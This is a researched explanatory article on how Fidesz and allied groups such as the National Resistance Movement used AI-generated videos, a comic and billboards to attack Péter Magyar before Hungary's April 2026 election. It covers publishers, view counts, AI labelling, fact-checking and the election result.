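# Fidesz's AI-generated attacks on Péter Magyar in Hungary's 2026 election campaign

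## The election, the parties and the first AI attacks

Hungary held a parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010 and wanted a fifth term in a row. Its only serious rival was Péter Magyar's party, Tisza. From the summer of 2025, Fidesz and allied groups attacked Magyar with comics, posters and above all videos made with generative AI. Some of these were plainly cartoons, but others showed Magyar speaking or acting in footage that a viewer could take for a real recording. Tisza won the election with more than two thirds of the seats.

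Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, catalogued the videos for Political Capital, a Budapest research institute. They concluded that governmental actors had never before spread deepfakes on such a scale in an EU country. They give no comparable count for other countries, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Individual videos drew 10, 17 and 28 million views in a country with 8.1 million registered voters, though one person can view a video many times.

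### Orbán, Magyar and Tisza

Orbán was prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and returned to office in 2010. Fidesz runs jointly with a small Christian Democratic partner, so official results list the two as Fidesz-KDNP. The alliance won two thirds of the seats in four consecutive elections, enough to amend Hungary's constitution. Pablo Hispán, the Spanish parliamentarian who led the Council of Europe's observers at the 2026 vote, writes in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026) that Fidesz used those majorities to rewrite the electoral rules and to choose who sat on the courts, the media regulator and the audit office. Of the 199 seats in parliament, 106 go to the leading candidate in each constituency and 93 to party lists, and a compensation rule tends to enlarge the winner's share.

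Magyar, a lawyer and former diplomat, joined Fidesz in 2002 and was married until 2023 to Judit Varga, who served as Orbán's justice minister. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped cover up child sexual abuse, and that Varga had countersigned the pardon. Both women resigned. Magyar gave up his government-related posts and went on Partizán, a YouTube channel sympathetic to the opposition, to attack the system he had belonged to. The interview went viral. In March he drew tens of thousands of people to a rally in Budapest and released a recording in which Varga described government interference in a corruption case.

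Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* (2026) is not quite right that Magyar launched Tisza that same month. Attila Szabó and Boldizsár Deák founded the party in the town of Eger in October 2020, and it was too small to take part in the 2022 election. Magyar launched a movement in March 2024, but he had no time to register a new party before the European Parliament election that June, so in April he joined Tisza and headed its list. The party won 29.6% of the vote against 44.8% for Fidesz, and he became its president in July. Its name combines the Hungarian words for respect and freedom and is also the name of the country's second-longest river, which is why the makers of the attack videos kept putting him in water.

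### What the polls showed

During 2025 Tisza caught up with Fidesz in independent polls and then passed it. By 2025 more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the election by the democracy network D-Hub with Stefánia Kapronczay, Nóra Schultz and Máté Varga. *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election* (Szelényi, 2026) put Tisza's lead in January at 10 to 12 points. In an article for the think tank CEPA in the last week of the campaign, Szelényi, a former Hungarian MP, cited a poll average with Tisza 9 to 12 points ahead and individual surveys with a gap of 20 among decided voters. According to Global Voices, the BBC reported on 1 April that Tisza led Fidesz by 58% to 35%.

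Institutes close to the government reported that Fidesz was ahead. In February, Alapjogokért Központ, or the Center for Fundamental Rights, announced a seven-point Fidesz lead. According to Hispán, civil society groups named the center as one of the organisations amplifying the governing party's messages. Tisza eventually won by 14.6 points, a larger margin than in the poll average but a smaller one than in the survey the BBC reported.

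Magyar's lead in the polls did not guarantee him a majority. Szelényi cites preliminary modelling of the redrawn constituencies in which an opposition party might need about 55% of the vote for a bare majority of seats, while Fidesz could win two thirds of them with 45%. On those figures, Fidesz could win without overtaking Magyar if it cut his support by a few points.

### Who published the material

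Fidesz published much of the AI content under its own name. The party's central Facebook page, its Budapest branch and its parliamentary group all posted AI videos, as did Balázs Orbán, political director and campaign chief to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán (no relation). Viktor Orbán's own page rarely carried AI content, but when it did, the content drew more than a million views. He also founded the Fight Club, a Facebook group for committed supporters, whose administrators posted some of the most violent clips.

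The most-viewed videos, however, mostly came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM, its Hungarian acronym), which is formally separate from Fidesz. Governing-party politicians and pro-government media figures founded it in December 2024, according to *Hungarian pro-government movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube* (2025), from the independent Hungarian news site Telex. Orbán publicly joined it. "The work of the National Resistance Movement is important," he wrote in *Facebook statement by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán*, before asking as many people as possible to complete its petition.

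NEM's business and personnel links also suggest ties to Fidesz. The company that buys NEM's advertising has one member, Bence Apáti, a pro-government media personality. *Propaganda machine* (2025), by the investigative outlet Átlátszó, which obtained the company's records, places its registered address at a law firm that Bence Tuzson, the justice minister at the time, used to own. Apáti uses the office for free. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reports that the owner of Megafon, the main network of pro-government influencers, had acquired NEM by October 2025. In March 2026 one of NEM's founders, Gábor Szűcs, appeared on Fidesz's list of parliamentary candidates, according to *The Endgame for Hungary*, a pre-election brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) that draws on the work of Lakmusz, an independent Hungarian fact-checking site. His candidacy is the hardest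 of these ties to explain away, since a party chooses its own candidates.

Átlátszó found that a company with €7,500 in starting capital had spent about €80,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements in July 2025 and about €175,000 on six YouTube videos. Apáti did not answer when the outlet asked about the source of the money. Nobody has shown from NEM's accounts that Fidesz paid for it, so "allied group" is a safe description.

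Megafon reportedly had a budget of €14.5 million in 2024, and Szelényi repeats an allegation that the money was public. In the summer of 2025 Orbán launched the Digital Civic Circles, Facebook groups for supporters who would find the Fight Club too rough. The groups gave Fidesz people to comment, react and share once Meta and Google stopped taking political advertisements that autumn. Global Voices says that most of the AI content spread from inside the Circles, but its one example, a page called "Not Our War", does not fit that claim. Demény and colleagues list the page as having an unknown background and few followers, and they found that it depended on paid advertising. Nobody has traced it to Fidesz or to a named ally, although its advertisements ran only in the constituency where Tuzson was the Fidesz candidate.

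Pro-government media spread the videos further. About 80% of Hungary's traditional media leaned towards the government, according to an estimate published by CEPA, as did the public broadcaster. In September 2025 the broadcaster's news programme aired an excerpt of NEM's AI footage in which an invented reporter interviews an invented citizen about the taxes Tisza would supposedly raise. Telex notes that the broadcast gave viewers no indication that the reporter, the citizen and the street were artificial.

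### Stylised scenes and deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Read literally, this definition covers nearly every video about Magyar in this campaign, including the one of him sailing down the Tisza in a bathtub. The more serious cases are those a viewer could mistake for a recording. In a stylised scene like the bathtub one, the plot or the look makes it clear that the events are invented. A deepfake in the narrower sense looks like ordinary footage, with a familiar face, a believable setting and a sentence the person might conceivably have said.

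EDMO's brief uses much the same division. Lakmusz judged most of the government side's AI content easy to recognise and unlikely to deceive, so it decided not to fact-check scenes such as the one in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones Magyar with orders. It saw more potential for deception in a realistic clip that showed Magyar saying things about pensions he had never said. The brief also reports a warning from experts that AI scenes can affect people who know they are watching fiction, so content that is easy to recognise may still do harm.

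In October 2025 the Fidesz parliamentary group posted footage of a real Magyar rally with an AI-generated sequence spliced into it. Telex thought this went further than earlier clips because the rally had taken place, and a viewer who remembered it had less reason to doubt the rest of the video.

### The first videos, summer 2025

Fidesz and its circle had occasionally used AI images since 2023 and began in earnest in the spring of 2025, according to Telex's *Fidesz and AI*, which reviewed the material that August. Máté Kocsis, the leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group, posted two of the early videos of Magyar. In one, Magyar laughs loudly as he cuts through the fence on the Serbian border with pliers. In the other, he looks at himself in a pocket mirror while Budapest's airport collapses behind him.

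NEM preferred to ridicule Magyar. Its videos showed him as Ken, Barbie's companion, waving a Pride flag beside Klára Dobrev and Gergely Karácsony, two politicians of the older opposition. They also showed him sitting in a plastic bathtub on the Tisza river with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The movement paid Facebook for tens of millions of views of them.

None of this looks like an attempt at a perfect forgery, and Telex suggests why that may not have mattered. The makers of the border fence video gain if a viewer believes it, if someone merely hears that Magyar cut the fence and that a video of it exists, or if a viewer who sees through it comes away thinking he would do such a thing. Fidesz had made the same accusation on billboards in 2018, when it claimed that the opposition leaders of the day would tear the fence down together. Telex's argument is plausible, but its evidence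 is thin and consists mostly of comments under the posts from people who had evidently taken AI clips for real.

László Palkovics, the government's AI commissioner, told an audience that summer that "the election shouldn't be about who has more computer power." He wanted both a code of ethics and a bill restricting the political use of AI in place before the vote. A week later an administrator of the Fight Club posted an AI video in which Ukrainian soldiers drag a man away from his family and beat him to death. The video referred to József Sebestyén, who according to the Hungarian government had died during forced conscription in Ukraine. When Telex asked about it, the Government Information Centre replied that it was glad someone had made it. Palkovics also defended such clips with the standard argument that everyone can see they are AI. When Demény and colleagues reviewed the law two days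 before the election, Hungary still had no comprehensive rules on AI in political communication.

Balázs Németh, the spokesman of the Fidesz parliamentary group, complained on his morning talk show that AI-generated political videos were flooding the internet and endangering lives. He probably meant clips satirizing Fidesz, such as those of the YouTube channel Éájország, which had no advertising budget. By October he was smiling as he introduced an AI video of Magyar on the same show.

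### From the first videos to the result

The dates of the videos from October onwards come from the catalogue by Demény and colleagues, and the dates of Meta's ban and the official campaign come from EDMO.

- Summer 2025: Kocsis posts the border-fence video, NEM advertises the bathtub video, and Palkovics asks for limits.
- 6 October 2025: Meta ends political advertising on its platforms in the EU, following a similar step by Google.
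- 13 October 2025: The Fidesz parliamentary group posts altered rally footage in which Magyar smashes a cardboard figure of Orbán.
- 28 October 2025: Balázs Orbán posts the deepfake of Magyar on pensions.
- 4 February 2026: Viktor Orbán's page carries the video of von der Leyen's telephone call.
- 18 February 2026: Fidesz's Budapest branch posts a video of a soldier's execution, three days before the official campaign opens.
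- 12 April 2026: Tisza wins 53.2% of the list vote and 141 seats, Fidesz 38.6% and 52 seats, on a turnout of 79%. Orbán concedes that night.
- 9 May 2026: Magyar takes office as prime minister.

The result is from the National Election Office's final count, as reported in Diplomacy & Trade's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026). Tisza received 3,385,890 list votes and Fidesz 2,458,337. The remaining six seats went to the far-right party Our Homeland. The highlights of *Breaking the Spell* give a higher figure for Tisza, 55.3%, because they use its share of the constituency vote. Turnout was 78.99% of all eligible voters, or 79.69% of those with an address in Hungary. *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026), from the national statistical office (KSH), gives a preliminary turnout of 79.6%, well above the previous high of 70.5% in 2002.

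Tisza took 71% of the seats with less than 55% of the list vote, the share the modellers thought an opposition party might need for a bare majority. It won 96 of the 106 constituencies and benefited from the same electoral rules that had magnified Fidesz's successive victories.

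## The "Two-Faced" comic and the street posters

By March 2026 Fidesz had also published a comic attacking Magyar, *Én, a kétarcú* ("I, the Two-Faced"), and posters with that title hung at bus stops in Budapest. According to Global Voices, the comic shows Magyar pretending to stand with the people of Hungary and lying to them while secretly working for Ursula von der Leyen.

Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, the government put up billboards that portrayed Magyar and other opposition politicians as servants of the European Commission, and of von der Leyen in particular. "I laugh at these posters," Magyar told Euronews, adding that he would never be a leftist or her puppet. The February 2026 video of von der Leyen's telephone call makes much the same accusation and ends with the line that Péter "cannot say no to them", according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with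 AI video*.

The comic portrayed Magyar not only as a servant but as someone who deceived his own voters about whom he served. This was easy to suggest about someone who had turned on Fidesz after two decades in the party. It also let Fidesz avoid addressing his actual positions. Tisza's programme opposed fast-track EU membership for Ukraine and promised a binding referendum on the question, as Uszkiewicz pointed out in *Soros is out — Zelensky is in* (2026), an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent. A voter who accepts the comic's premise can dismiss these positions, and anything else reassuring Magyar says, as part of the deception.

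Fidesz advertised the comic on billboards and at bus stops, next to its other campaign material, and Global Voices describes the ads as a common sight. The outlet does not give a print run or explain how readers got copies. The ads may have mattered more than the comic itself, because the title alone accuses Magyar of being two-faced, and people could read it without opening the comic.

### Did AI make the pictures?

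The evidence that AI was involved is a photo caption in which Global Voices describes the bus-stop posters as created with AI from the comics that Orbán's party used against Magyar. Andor Elekes, who took the photo, describes it only as a Fidesz election or propaganda poster in Budapest, in text that the outlet reprints in the credit, and does not mention AI.

The caption can be read in two ways. Someone may have fed drawings from the comic into an image generator to produce the posters, in which case a human artist could have drawn the comic. Alternatively, AI may have made the comic as well, and the posters reuse its pictures. Global Voices does not name an artist, studio or program that would show which reading is correct.

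It is reasonable to guess that AI was used for both the comic and the posters. Zsófia Fülöp, a journalist at Lakmusz, told the BBC that generative AI was "omnipresent" in the campaign, above all in the communication of the ruling party, its media and its proxies. The lack of an AI notice on a poster would not show that it was made without AI, because Fidesz labelled only some of its AI material. But the party's general habits are weaker evidence than something specific to this comic, and the Global Voices article has mistakes elsewhere, including about when Tisza began. It is fairly certain that Fidesz produced and promoted the comic. AI was probably used in the posters, but whether it was used in the comic is unknown.

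Global Voices also groups the comic with realistic AI videos and writes that many citizens cannot tell such images from fact. That worry is fair for the deepfakes but makes little sense for a comic, which no reader takes for a recording. If the comic misled anyone, it did so by claiming that Magyar secretly worked for von der Leyen, and a hand-drawn comic could have made that claim just as well.

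### Magyar, Zelensky and von der Leyen on the billboards

Another billboard showed Magyar with Zelensky and von der Leyen above the slogan "They themselves are the risk." AFP photographed it in Budapest on 3 March 2026 and, in a caption printed with Uszkiewicz's article, called it pro-government without naming a sponsor. Two days later, in a set of captioned press photographs titled *Campaigning Intensifies Ahead Of The 2026 Hungarian General Election*, Widak (2026) attributed billboards of the same three people to Fidesz. Widak wrote that they had "heavily blanketed" the city, except for the area right around the parliament building, which is traditionally kept clear of large advertisements. Widak does not quote the slogan, but this is almost certainly the same billboard, since it showed the same three people in the same week.

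Neither caption mentions AI, so its use here is unconfirmed. The designers would not have needed it, because press photographs of all three politicians are plentiful and anyone with ordinary editing software can put them side by side.

AFP's picture shows a second billboard next to this one, with Zelensky's portrait and the words "Let's not let Zelensky have the last laugh." Uszkiewicz recognised the slogan from an older campaign against George Soros, the Hungarian-born American financier. Uszkiewicz also traces how Zelensky's role changed across thousands of billboards, from a puppet of Brussels in 2025 to an ally of Magyar later. Tying Zelensky to Magyar turned a long campaign against Ukraine into one against Tisza.

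The golden toilet billboard came from NEM. It showed Magyar with von der Leyen and Zelensky beside a gold toilet, and the text read, "They raise taxes and spend your money on a golden toilet." Telex's *From the golden toilet to the golden convoy*, a history of the anti-Ukraine campaign written after the election, calls the billboard the lowest point of the genre. The caption combines two accusations that Fidesz and its allies usually made separately: that Tisza planned to raise taxes, and that Ukraine was a corrupt country living on other people's money.

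According to Telex, a company belonging to István Kovács of the influencer network Megafon was responsible for the billboard. That fits with Megafon's owner having taken over NEM and makes the billboard the work of an ally, but it doesn't show who ultimately paid for it. Telex does not say how the designers made the picture. AI is plausible, since NEM used it constantly in its videos, but the invented scene could just as easily be a photomontage.

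NEM had already put up two other billboards of Magyar in 2025. One showed Zelensky embracing him in front of von der Leyen and Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a former chief of the Hungarian armed forces who had joined Tisza, and presented all four as working together for the war. Telex reports that it appeared near schools several times. The other began as a video in which NEM listed similarities between Magyar and Zelensky and ended by sweeping both men onto a dustpan. NEM then turned the comparison into a billboard showing them as newly hatched chicks. Telex again leaves open whether AI made the image. The reuse at least shows that NEM could move an idea from video to billboards, which Meta and Google did not control.

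### The AI-generated Zelensky

The best-attested AI image on Hungarian streets showed Zelensky, not Magyar. Associated Press' *Hungary's Orbán stakes his reelection on anti-Ukraine message* (2026) includes photographs, taken in Budapest on 23 February, of a billboard with an image of Zelensky that the agency describes as AI-generated. He is flanked by European officials, and the text reads "We Don't Pay." One copy hung at a bus stop. Telex also describes an AI-generated Zelensky "staring diabolically into the camera".

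The billboard was probably the government's, though Associated Press names no sponsor in its captions. In January 2026 the government had launched what it called the National Petition, against EU aid to Ukraine, further funding of the war and higher energy bills. "We Don't Pay" is the answer the government wanted. A petition billboard that Widak photographed in March also shows Zelensky with European politicians, in this case von der Leyen and Manfred Weber. Weber leads the European People's Party, the centre-right group to which Tisza belongs in the European Parliament. Daily News Hungary's *Von der Leyen reappears in Orbán Cabinet's negative poster campaign* describes earlier government posters that showed the same three faces with a red X over them.

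If the government was the sponsor, taxpayers paid for the image. Népszava's *Minden korábbinál drágább lett a Fidesz utolsó uszító kampánya, a nemzeti petíció* reports that the petition cost 22.2 billion forints (roughly €60 million), including 18.2 billion for advertising, according to figures the news site 24.hu obtained through a freedom-of-information request. No earlier government campaign of the kind had cost as much. The advertising figure covers all forms of advertising, not just billboards, but it is far larger than the monthly sums that NEM was known to spend online.

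Népszava describes the petition as an attack on Ukraine, Zelensky and the EU whose real target was Tisza. That reading is hard to fault, because the petition ran until a few days before the vote, while Fidesz's billboards showed Magyar beside two of the people the petition attacked. A passer-by who saw both could make the connection without seeing Magyar's face on the government's poster, so the state could pay for half of the message without naming him.

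### Why print still mattered

EDMO counts the platforms' ban on political advertising among three important influences on information in the campaign, but the ban did not apply to printed posters. To put up a billboard, a party has to rent the space and have the poster printed, but no American platform reviews it.

According to Budappest's *Why Budapest's Streets Are Still Covered in Election Posters*, Hungarian electoral law counts nearly anything as a campaign poster, including banners, flyers and projected images of any size, and requires only that it carry the publisher's name and address. By that account, the rule doesn't cover how the image was made or whether its claim is true. It does let readers see who is answerable for a poster, which they can't do with an anonymous Facebook page, although the name may be that of a company and the money may come from elsewhere.

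Posters also reach people who don't use Facebook or don't follow politics there. A viewer can scroll past a video, and an algorithm may never show it to anyone outside Fidesz's own following, but a billboard on a commuter route reaches Tisza voters, undecided voters and children every day. The posters' style suits a quick glance. An essay on Fidesz posters at 4liberty.eu describes their bold capitals, stark contrasts and aggressive close-ups of demonised faces as closer to war propaganda than to democratic persuasion.

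But a poster has room for only one picture and one line, and it cannot make Magyar appear to say something in his own voice, which is what made the deepfakes dangerous. AI is therefore less important in print. The government already had billboards of Magyar as von der Leyen's servant in 2024, before Fidesz began using generative AI in earnest, and the later ones made the same point. The comic's audience also can't be compared with that of the videos, because Facebook videos have view counts, however flawed, while the "Two-Faced" posters have no comparable measure.

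Fidesz's opponents also used street posters. In the first days of January 2026, billboards across Budapest showed the faces of journalists and bloggers from pro-government media under the words "They lie to you with your money," according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* (2026).

### Defaced and rewritten posters

Someone had defaced the petition billboard that Widak photographed in a Budapest park on 4 March. One of the Associated Press pictures shows a man repairing a partly damaged poster of the AI-generated Zelensky. The agency does not give the cause, which could have been a protester or the February weather. Magyar appears on neither poster, and the two cases do not show how common such damage was.

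Peter Heindl, a lawyer and history teacher, had for years been openly covering government posters with his own satirical and critical messages. He calls this "correcting" them. In DW's *Hungary election* (2026), from late March, he argues that the state must remain neutral and that posters repeating Fidesz's campaign messages at public expense are illegal propaganda. He objects to the public funding, so his argument applies to the petition whether or not AI drew Zelensky's face. It would not apply to the "Two-Faced" posters if Fidesz paid for them from its own campaign funds.

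After the election, a new comic with Viktor Orbán on the cover was published in reply to the first. The news site Index reviewed it on 27 June 2026 under a headline that presents it as an act of revenge, *Revansra vágytak, megjelent az Én, a nagyarcú* (F. Tóth, Sümegi and colleagues, 2026). The new comic's title, *Én, a nagyarcú*, changes half a word of the original. It literally means "I, the Big-Faced", and "big-faced" is Hungarian for someone who thinks too much of himself.

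## Videos that showed Magyar serving Brussels and Kyiv

Fidesz built a campaign, online and on the streets, around the slogan "He cannot say no to them." "He" was Magyar, and Fidesz left "them" undefined, so it could mean von der Leyen, Zelensky or Brussels in general. AI videos published between October 2025 and February 2026 dramatized the accusation. In these videos, Zelensky recommends Tisza's phone app, and von der Leyen tells Magyar where to drive and later calls him on a red telephone. The most notorious video shows an officer executing a Hungarian soldier and does not feature Magyar.

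The dates and view counts below come from Political Capital's catalogue, which has an English edition by Demény and colleagues and a later Hungarian edition, Political Capital (2026).

| Date | Publisher | Scene | AI notice | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2025 | Viktor Orbán | Zelensky presents Tisza's app | Not recorded | 1.2 million |
| 6 November 2025 | NEM | Zelensky tracks the app's users | Not recorded | 10 million |
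| 28 November 2025 | NEM | Von der Leyen directs Magyar's driving | Not recorded | 9.2 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Viktor Orbán | Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | In the caption | 1.8 million |
| 4 February 2026, hours later | NEM | The same telephone call | None | 3.7 million |
| 18 February 2026 | Fidesz, Budapest branch | Execution of a soldier | None reported | 700,000 |
| 19 February 2026 | Fidesz, central page | The same execution | None reported | 818,000 |

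"Not recorded" means that neither edition mentions whether the post carried a label. NEM did not label the telephone video, so it may not have labeled the earlier videos either, but that is a guess.

NEM's numbers are higher than Orbán's largely because NEM paid to promote its videos. One of its six advertisements for the car video reached 897,000 Facebook accounts, so the video was seen by at least that many, equal to about a ninth of the electorate. The total for all six advertisements would be higher but would count many people more than once.

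### Zelensky and Tisza's phone app

In September 2025, Fidesz began attacking Tisza's mobile app for supporters. Users' data leaked or was stolen in two incidents. According to Political Capital, Fidesz used these incidents to build the story that Ukrainian developers had made the app and that the data had ended up with Ukraine's leadership.

The video on Orbán's page was a mock advertisement for the app, with Zelensky as the salesman. He calls it "fast, smart, and all your data is safe with me in Kyiv." The post was captioned "Tiszafon. Made in Ukraine." Few viewers can have thought that the real Zelensky recorded the video, since he would be confessing to stealing Hungarian voters' data. But a viewer could get the joke and still believe that the app was Ukrainian.

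NEM's video shows Zelensky watching live as people who have downloaded the app move around. The English edition of the catalogue dates the video "November 613", which could be a misprint for the 6th or the 13th. The Hungarian edition, published four weeks later, gives 6 November.

Tisza did have a serious data breach that month. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, reports that the personal data of 200,000 party activists and supporters leaked from the app. Orbán's video was already online, so the leak cannot have prompted it, but it must have made NEM's video more effective. Tisza's supporters had good reason to worry about who had their details, and NEM offered them an answer. The leak does not show who wrote the software or whether the Ukrainian government received any data, and Political Capital treats the claims about both as Fidesz's narrative rather than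 as findings.

The November video also differs from the others because Zelensky's tracking screen threatens anyone with the app on their phone, while von der Leyen's orders to Magyar would, if real, affect Hungary as a whole. The November video may have put some people off registering as Tisza supporters, but nobody has measured whether it did.

### Von der Leyen in the passenger seat

In the car video, Magyar drives while von der Leyen, sitting next to him, tells him to head for war, Brussels and tax increases. The video is an AI-generated political cartoon. Viewers would not mistake it for footage of a real event, however realistic the faces, because nobody can drive to war or tax increases as destinations.

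The destinations combine two lines of attack. Fidesz had spent much of the autumn accusing Tisza of secretly planning to raise taxes, while the war was part of its campaign against Ukraine. With von der Leyen giving directions, both were portrayed as orders from Brussels, and the tax claim could still worry voters who cared little about Ukraine.

The Hungarian edition adds that NEM published the video as part of the campaign for the "national consultation", a questionnaire the government sends to voters. That campaign had already presented Magyar as von der Leyen's puppet, including in a video on the government's Facebook page. NEM's video made the same argument with the same two characters, though this does not show that the state paid NEM.

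### The red telephone

The February video is set in a thunderstorm, in a style that Daily News Hungary compares to the film *Sin City*. Von der Leyen calls Magyar on a red landline and tells him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. He asks her to wait, saying that "first the election must be won, then everything is possible."

Magyar's reply matters more than the order because it makes him look deceitful rather than just weak. He puts her off until after the vote, which implies that he knows Hungarians would object and intends to hide the plan from them. The "Two-Faced" comic makes the same accusation, but the video adds a line of dialogue that Magyar never spoke.

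Orbán's caption disclosed that the video was made with AI. "For now, this is only the work of artificial intelligence," he wrote, warning that after 12 April, "following a bad decision, it could become reality." NEM's caption made a similar prediction about what would happen when the phone rang, but BBC's *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years* found that it did not disclose the use of AI. NEM's post received about two thirds of the combined views.

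A notice in a caption is easy to lose, because the next person to post the video writes a new caption. Orbán's government knew of a better method, which is to put the notice in the picture itself so that it is copied with the footage. In October 2025 Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office, posted a television clip that included AI footage of Magyar. According to Telex, the footage's creator had burned the words "AI-generated video" into the picture.

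The maker of the telephone video is unknown. The BBC asked NEM whether it had made the video and why it had posted it, but NEM did not comment. Orbán's post came a few hours before NEM's.

Magyar called the video fake and Orbán a "petty fraudster" who "would be immediately excluded from any fair competition." He announced legal action and asked his supporters to report the post to Meta, suggesting data protection and defamation among the possible grounds. He also proposed that Orbán record an "original version" with Vladimir Putin on the line, which he thought would be far more authentic. This was a good answer because it turned the accusation of taking foreign orders back on Orbán, while a complaint about AI alone would have left that accusation unanswered.

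The European Commission also criticised the misleading use of AI and urged Orbán to avoid deception and respect fair political communication, according to OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry is itself AI-generated and quotes no Commission official, so the exact wording is uncertain. As summarised, the criticism fits NEM's post better than Orbán's. Orbán had disclosed the use of AI, and the storm, the red telephone and von der Leyen's Hungarian made the scene hard to mistake for a recording. However, he gave no evidence that Magyar would obey such a call.

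### The execution video

Two weeks later Fidesz's Budapest branch posted a 33-second video about a girl waiting for her father to come home from a war. She asks her mother where he is and when she can see him again. Her mother answers "Soon" as a tear runs down her face, according to Worthy News' *Hungarian Opposition Slams War Execution Video As Orbán Campaign Escalates*. The father, in Hungarian uniform, is kneeling blindfolded in the mud beside three other soldiers when an officer shoots him. A voice-over then tells viewers not to let others decide the fate of their families and recommends Fidesz as the safe choice.

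Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026) confirmed that the video was made partly with Google's AI models. The report mentions no AI notice on the post. It does say that Gulyás did not deny the use of AI when he defended the video at a briefing, a detail Reuters would probably have left out if Fidesz had already disclosed it.

Lakmusz's brief for EDMO dates the video to January, which is almost certainly a mistake. Reuters reported the row on 19 February, and Political Capital's catalogue links to posts of the video by Fidesz's Budapest branch on 18 February and by the party's central page on 19 February.

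Unlike the telephone video, this one looked like real footage, and Demény and colleagues call it fully realistic. Fidesz's AI material had shown dead Hungarian soldiers before. In the summer of 2025, Telex reported, someone posted a video in the Fight Club, a group for committed supporters, that combined Orbán's voice with images of soldiers who were dead or bleeding from the head. This time the party showed the killing on its public pages and added a child. Around the same time, the pages "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path" were running ads with similar scenes. According to Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment*, "Not Our War" used the line "War takes everything away, don't risk it!", which is very close to the wording of the Fidesz voice-over.

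Magyar called the video "sickening, unforgivable and deeply outrageous" and "soulless manipulation," and demanded that Fidesz remove it and apologise to the public. He also told Orbán that anyone who failed to condemn such methods shared the responsibility, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán's Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video*. He objected mainly on moral grounds, accusing Fidesz of using children, executions and fear to win votes, a charge that would hold even if every viewer knew the footage was artificial.

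Gulyás answered that the war in Ukraine killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people every day. "What we see is the reality of the war," he said. But casualty figures from Ukraine are no evidence for the disputed claim that Hungarian soldiers would die there too if Tisza won. Nobody in the campaign, including Magyar, denied that soldiers were dying in Ukraine. Gulyás's description of the scene as reality is also hard to reconcile with the caption, in which Fidesz had called it "only a nightmare now".

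### From the soldier to Magyar

Without the accompanying text, the footage would look like an anti-war film. Demény and colleagues reconstructed the argument against Magyar that the video and text form together. According to this argument, Magyar has made a deal with Manfred Weber and cannot say no to the EU, while Brussels is preparing to escalate the war and wants to send troops to it. The conclusion is that a Tisza government would send Hungarian soldiers to fight and die in Ukraine, and that a vote for Fidesz is the safe choice because Fidesz will prevent this.

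The supposed deal with Weber builds on the fact that Tisza belongs to his group in the European Parliament, but that membership is public and is not an agreement about troops. Fidesz itself belonged to the same political family until 2021. Orbán went much further in a speech on 14 February, four days before the execution video appeared. He claimed that Weber and von der Leyen had orchestrated Tisza's rise because they needed "someone in Hungary who will never say no to Brussels' demands," as DW reported. He called it "crystal clear" that the oil business, the banks and the Brussels elite were preparing to form a government. The claim that Weber and von der Leyen orchestrated Tisza's rise is hard to believe because that rise began with the Hungarian pardon scandal.

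The claim that Brussels was about to send troops into the war has less support. Its nearest factual basis is probably the talks France and Britain had led about a force that might go to Ukraine after a ceasefire, but that force would not be sent to fight. Almost four years into the full-scale war, Daily News Hungary pointed out that none of the EU countries the Hungarian government called "pro-war" had sent troops to Ukraine. The EU also has no army, and each member state decides whether to deploy its soldiers.

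The slogan mattered so much because von der Leyen has no power to order Hungarian soldiers to Ukraine. The Hungarian government would have to agree, so the argument fails unless Magyar cannot refuse her. Fidesz offered no evidence that he couldn't, only the car and telephone videos, in which an AI-generated Magyar takes fictional orders. His party's programme on Ukraine's EU membership suggested the opposite.

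The claim that Magyar would send soldiers also contradicts what Tisza had told voters. According to Reuters, the party said it wanted peace and would send neither troops nor weapons. Fidesz had no document, recording or vote to suggest that Magyar planned to break that promise.

In a survey by the 21 Research Centre, published on the day Magyar condemned the video, 23% of voters thought that Tisza would lead Hungary into the war. The share was 57% among Fidesz voters and statistically zero among Tisza supporters. The survey came out too soon to measure the video's effect, but it suggests that most of the people Fidesz was addressing already accepted the video's conclusion and would not have needed the reasoning behind it.

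### How an invented scene became a forecast

The caption on the execution video said the scene was "only a nightmare now, but Brussels is preparing to make it a reality." Two weeks earlier, Orbán had similarly captioned the telephone video, writing that it was AI for the moment but could be real after a bad decision on 12 April.

A fact-checker who proves that no officer shot this soldier and that von der Leyen never made the call does not refute Fidesz's claim, which was about what would happen later. The publisher has already acknowledged that these events never took place.

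Fact-checkers could do little to test the forecast that soldiers would go to Ukraine under a Tisza government, because it concerned events after the 12 April election. If Fidesz had won, nobody could ever have tested it, and Orbán could have taken credit for preventing the war. If Tisza won and no soldiers left for Ukraine, Fidesz could still say that Brussels was preparing. Orbán's wording was even harder to disprove, since he said only that something "could become reality". Voters had to choose on 12 April, but nobody could start comparing the forecast with a Tisza government's actions until Magyar took office on 9 May.

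Lakmusz decided not to fact-check such scenes because doing so would have meant "stating the obvious", according to the EFCSN comment. It wrote analytical articles about the use of AI instead. That was a sensible use of a small newsroom's time, but it meant that openly invented videos could go without a formal fact-check. The realistic pension deepfake was in one respect easier to deal with, since a journalist could establish what Magyar had and had not said.

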